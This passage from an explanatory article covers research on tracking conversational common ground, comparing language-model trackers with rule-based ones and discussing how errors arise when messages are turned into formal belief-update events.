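| GPT-5-mini, or GPT-5 where it gave no usable output | 0.03 | 0.25 |

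None of the trackers did well from turn to turn. Qwen, a small model, was clearly the best at the end. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 did worse than the rules, though that difference could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the rules at a disadvantage, because the models had to predict the structure while the rules predicted what people agreed on, and people may agree about a block before anyone has placed it.

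When the researchers asked the models for the common ground instead, their final answers overlapped little with those of the rules (0.14 to 0.36). This doesn't show whether the models or the rules were wrong. In the tenth group, which never solved the puzzle, Qwen and GPT-5 matched the rules perfectly. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the group's confusion, which left hardly any common ground to find.

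### Turning words into events

All these systems need a correct list of events, and producing that list is their weakest point. The robot reasoned without error but missed cubes that moved too fast. Zhu and colleagues left the task to people, and even they often disagreed. Two annotators' descriptions of the gestures scored only 0.50 out of 1 for agreement, mainly because each noticed gestures that the other missed. For the gestures that both noticed, the score was 0.85. A tracker working directly from video would also have to solve this problem.

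He and colleagues' interpreter did well on benchmark texts that state every change plainly. When a change removed a premise that mattered to the conclusion, it recorded the removal in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. On the engineers' conversation, which was harder, Claude Sonnet 4, the best of four models overall, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of messages. In the four messages that mattered most, where a claim changed status or a new possibility came up, its rate was only 30%, and GPT-4o's was 50%. Some of these errors were minor, since a message can contain several operations, and newer models would probably do better.

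One of Alice's messages shows why this is difficult. She first agrees that the overloaded store would explain the login failures, then notices that the error messages don't fit. If the interpreter picked up only the first half, it would record her message as support. The claim would stay active, and later messages that rest on it would pass the check, because the program's guarantees apply only to what is in the record.

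Mistakes in a possible-worlds model can be even harder to correct. Suppose an agent writes "I doubt that the backup is corrupt", and the interpreter turns this into an announcement that the backup is fine. If the backup is in fact corrupt, the update removes the actual world, and no later announcement can restore it. Ranking worlds by plausibility makes such mistakes easier to correct, because an implausible world stays in the model. The program by He and colleagues does this for hypotheses, but observations still remove worlds.

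Errors also accumulate over a long conversation. If an interpreter gets 98% of messages right and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 messages without a mistake.

Software agents could avoid the translation by posting formal entries alongside their text, such as "claim 12 withdrawn". But an agent would have to realise that it was withdrawing a claim, and Alice realised this only halfway through her message.
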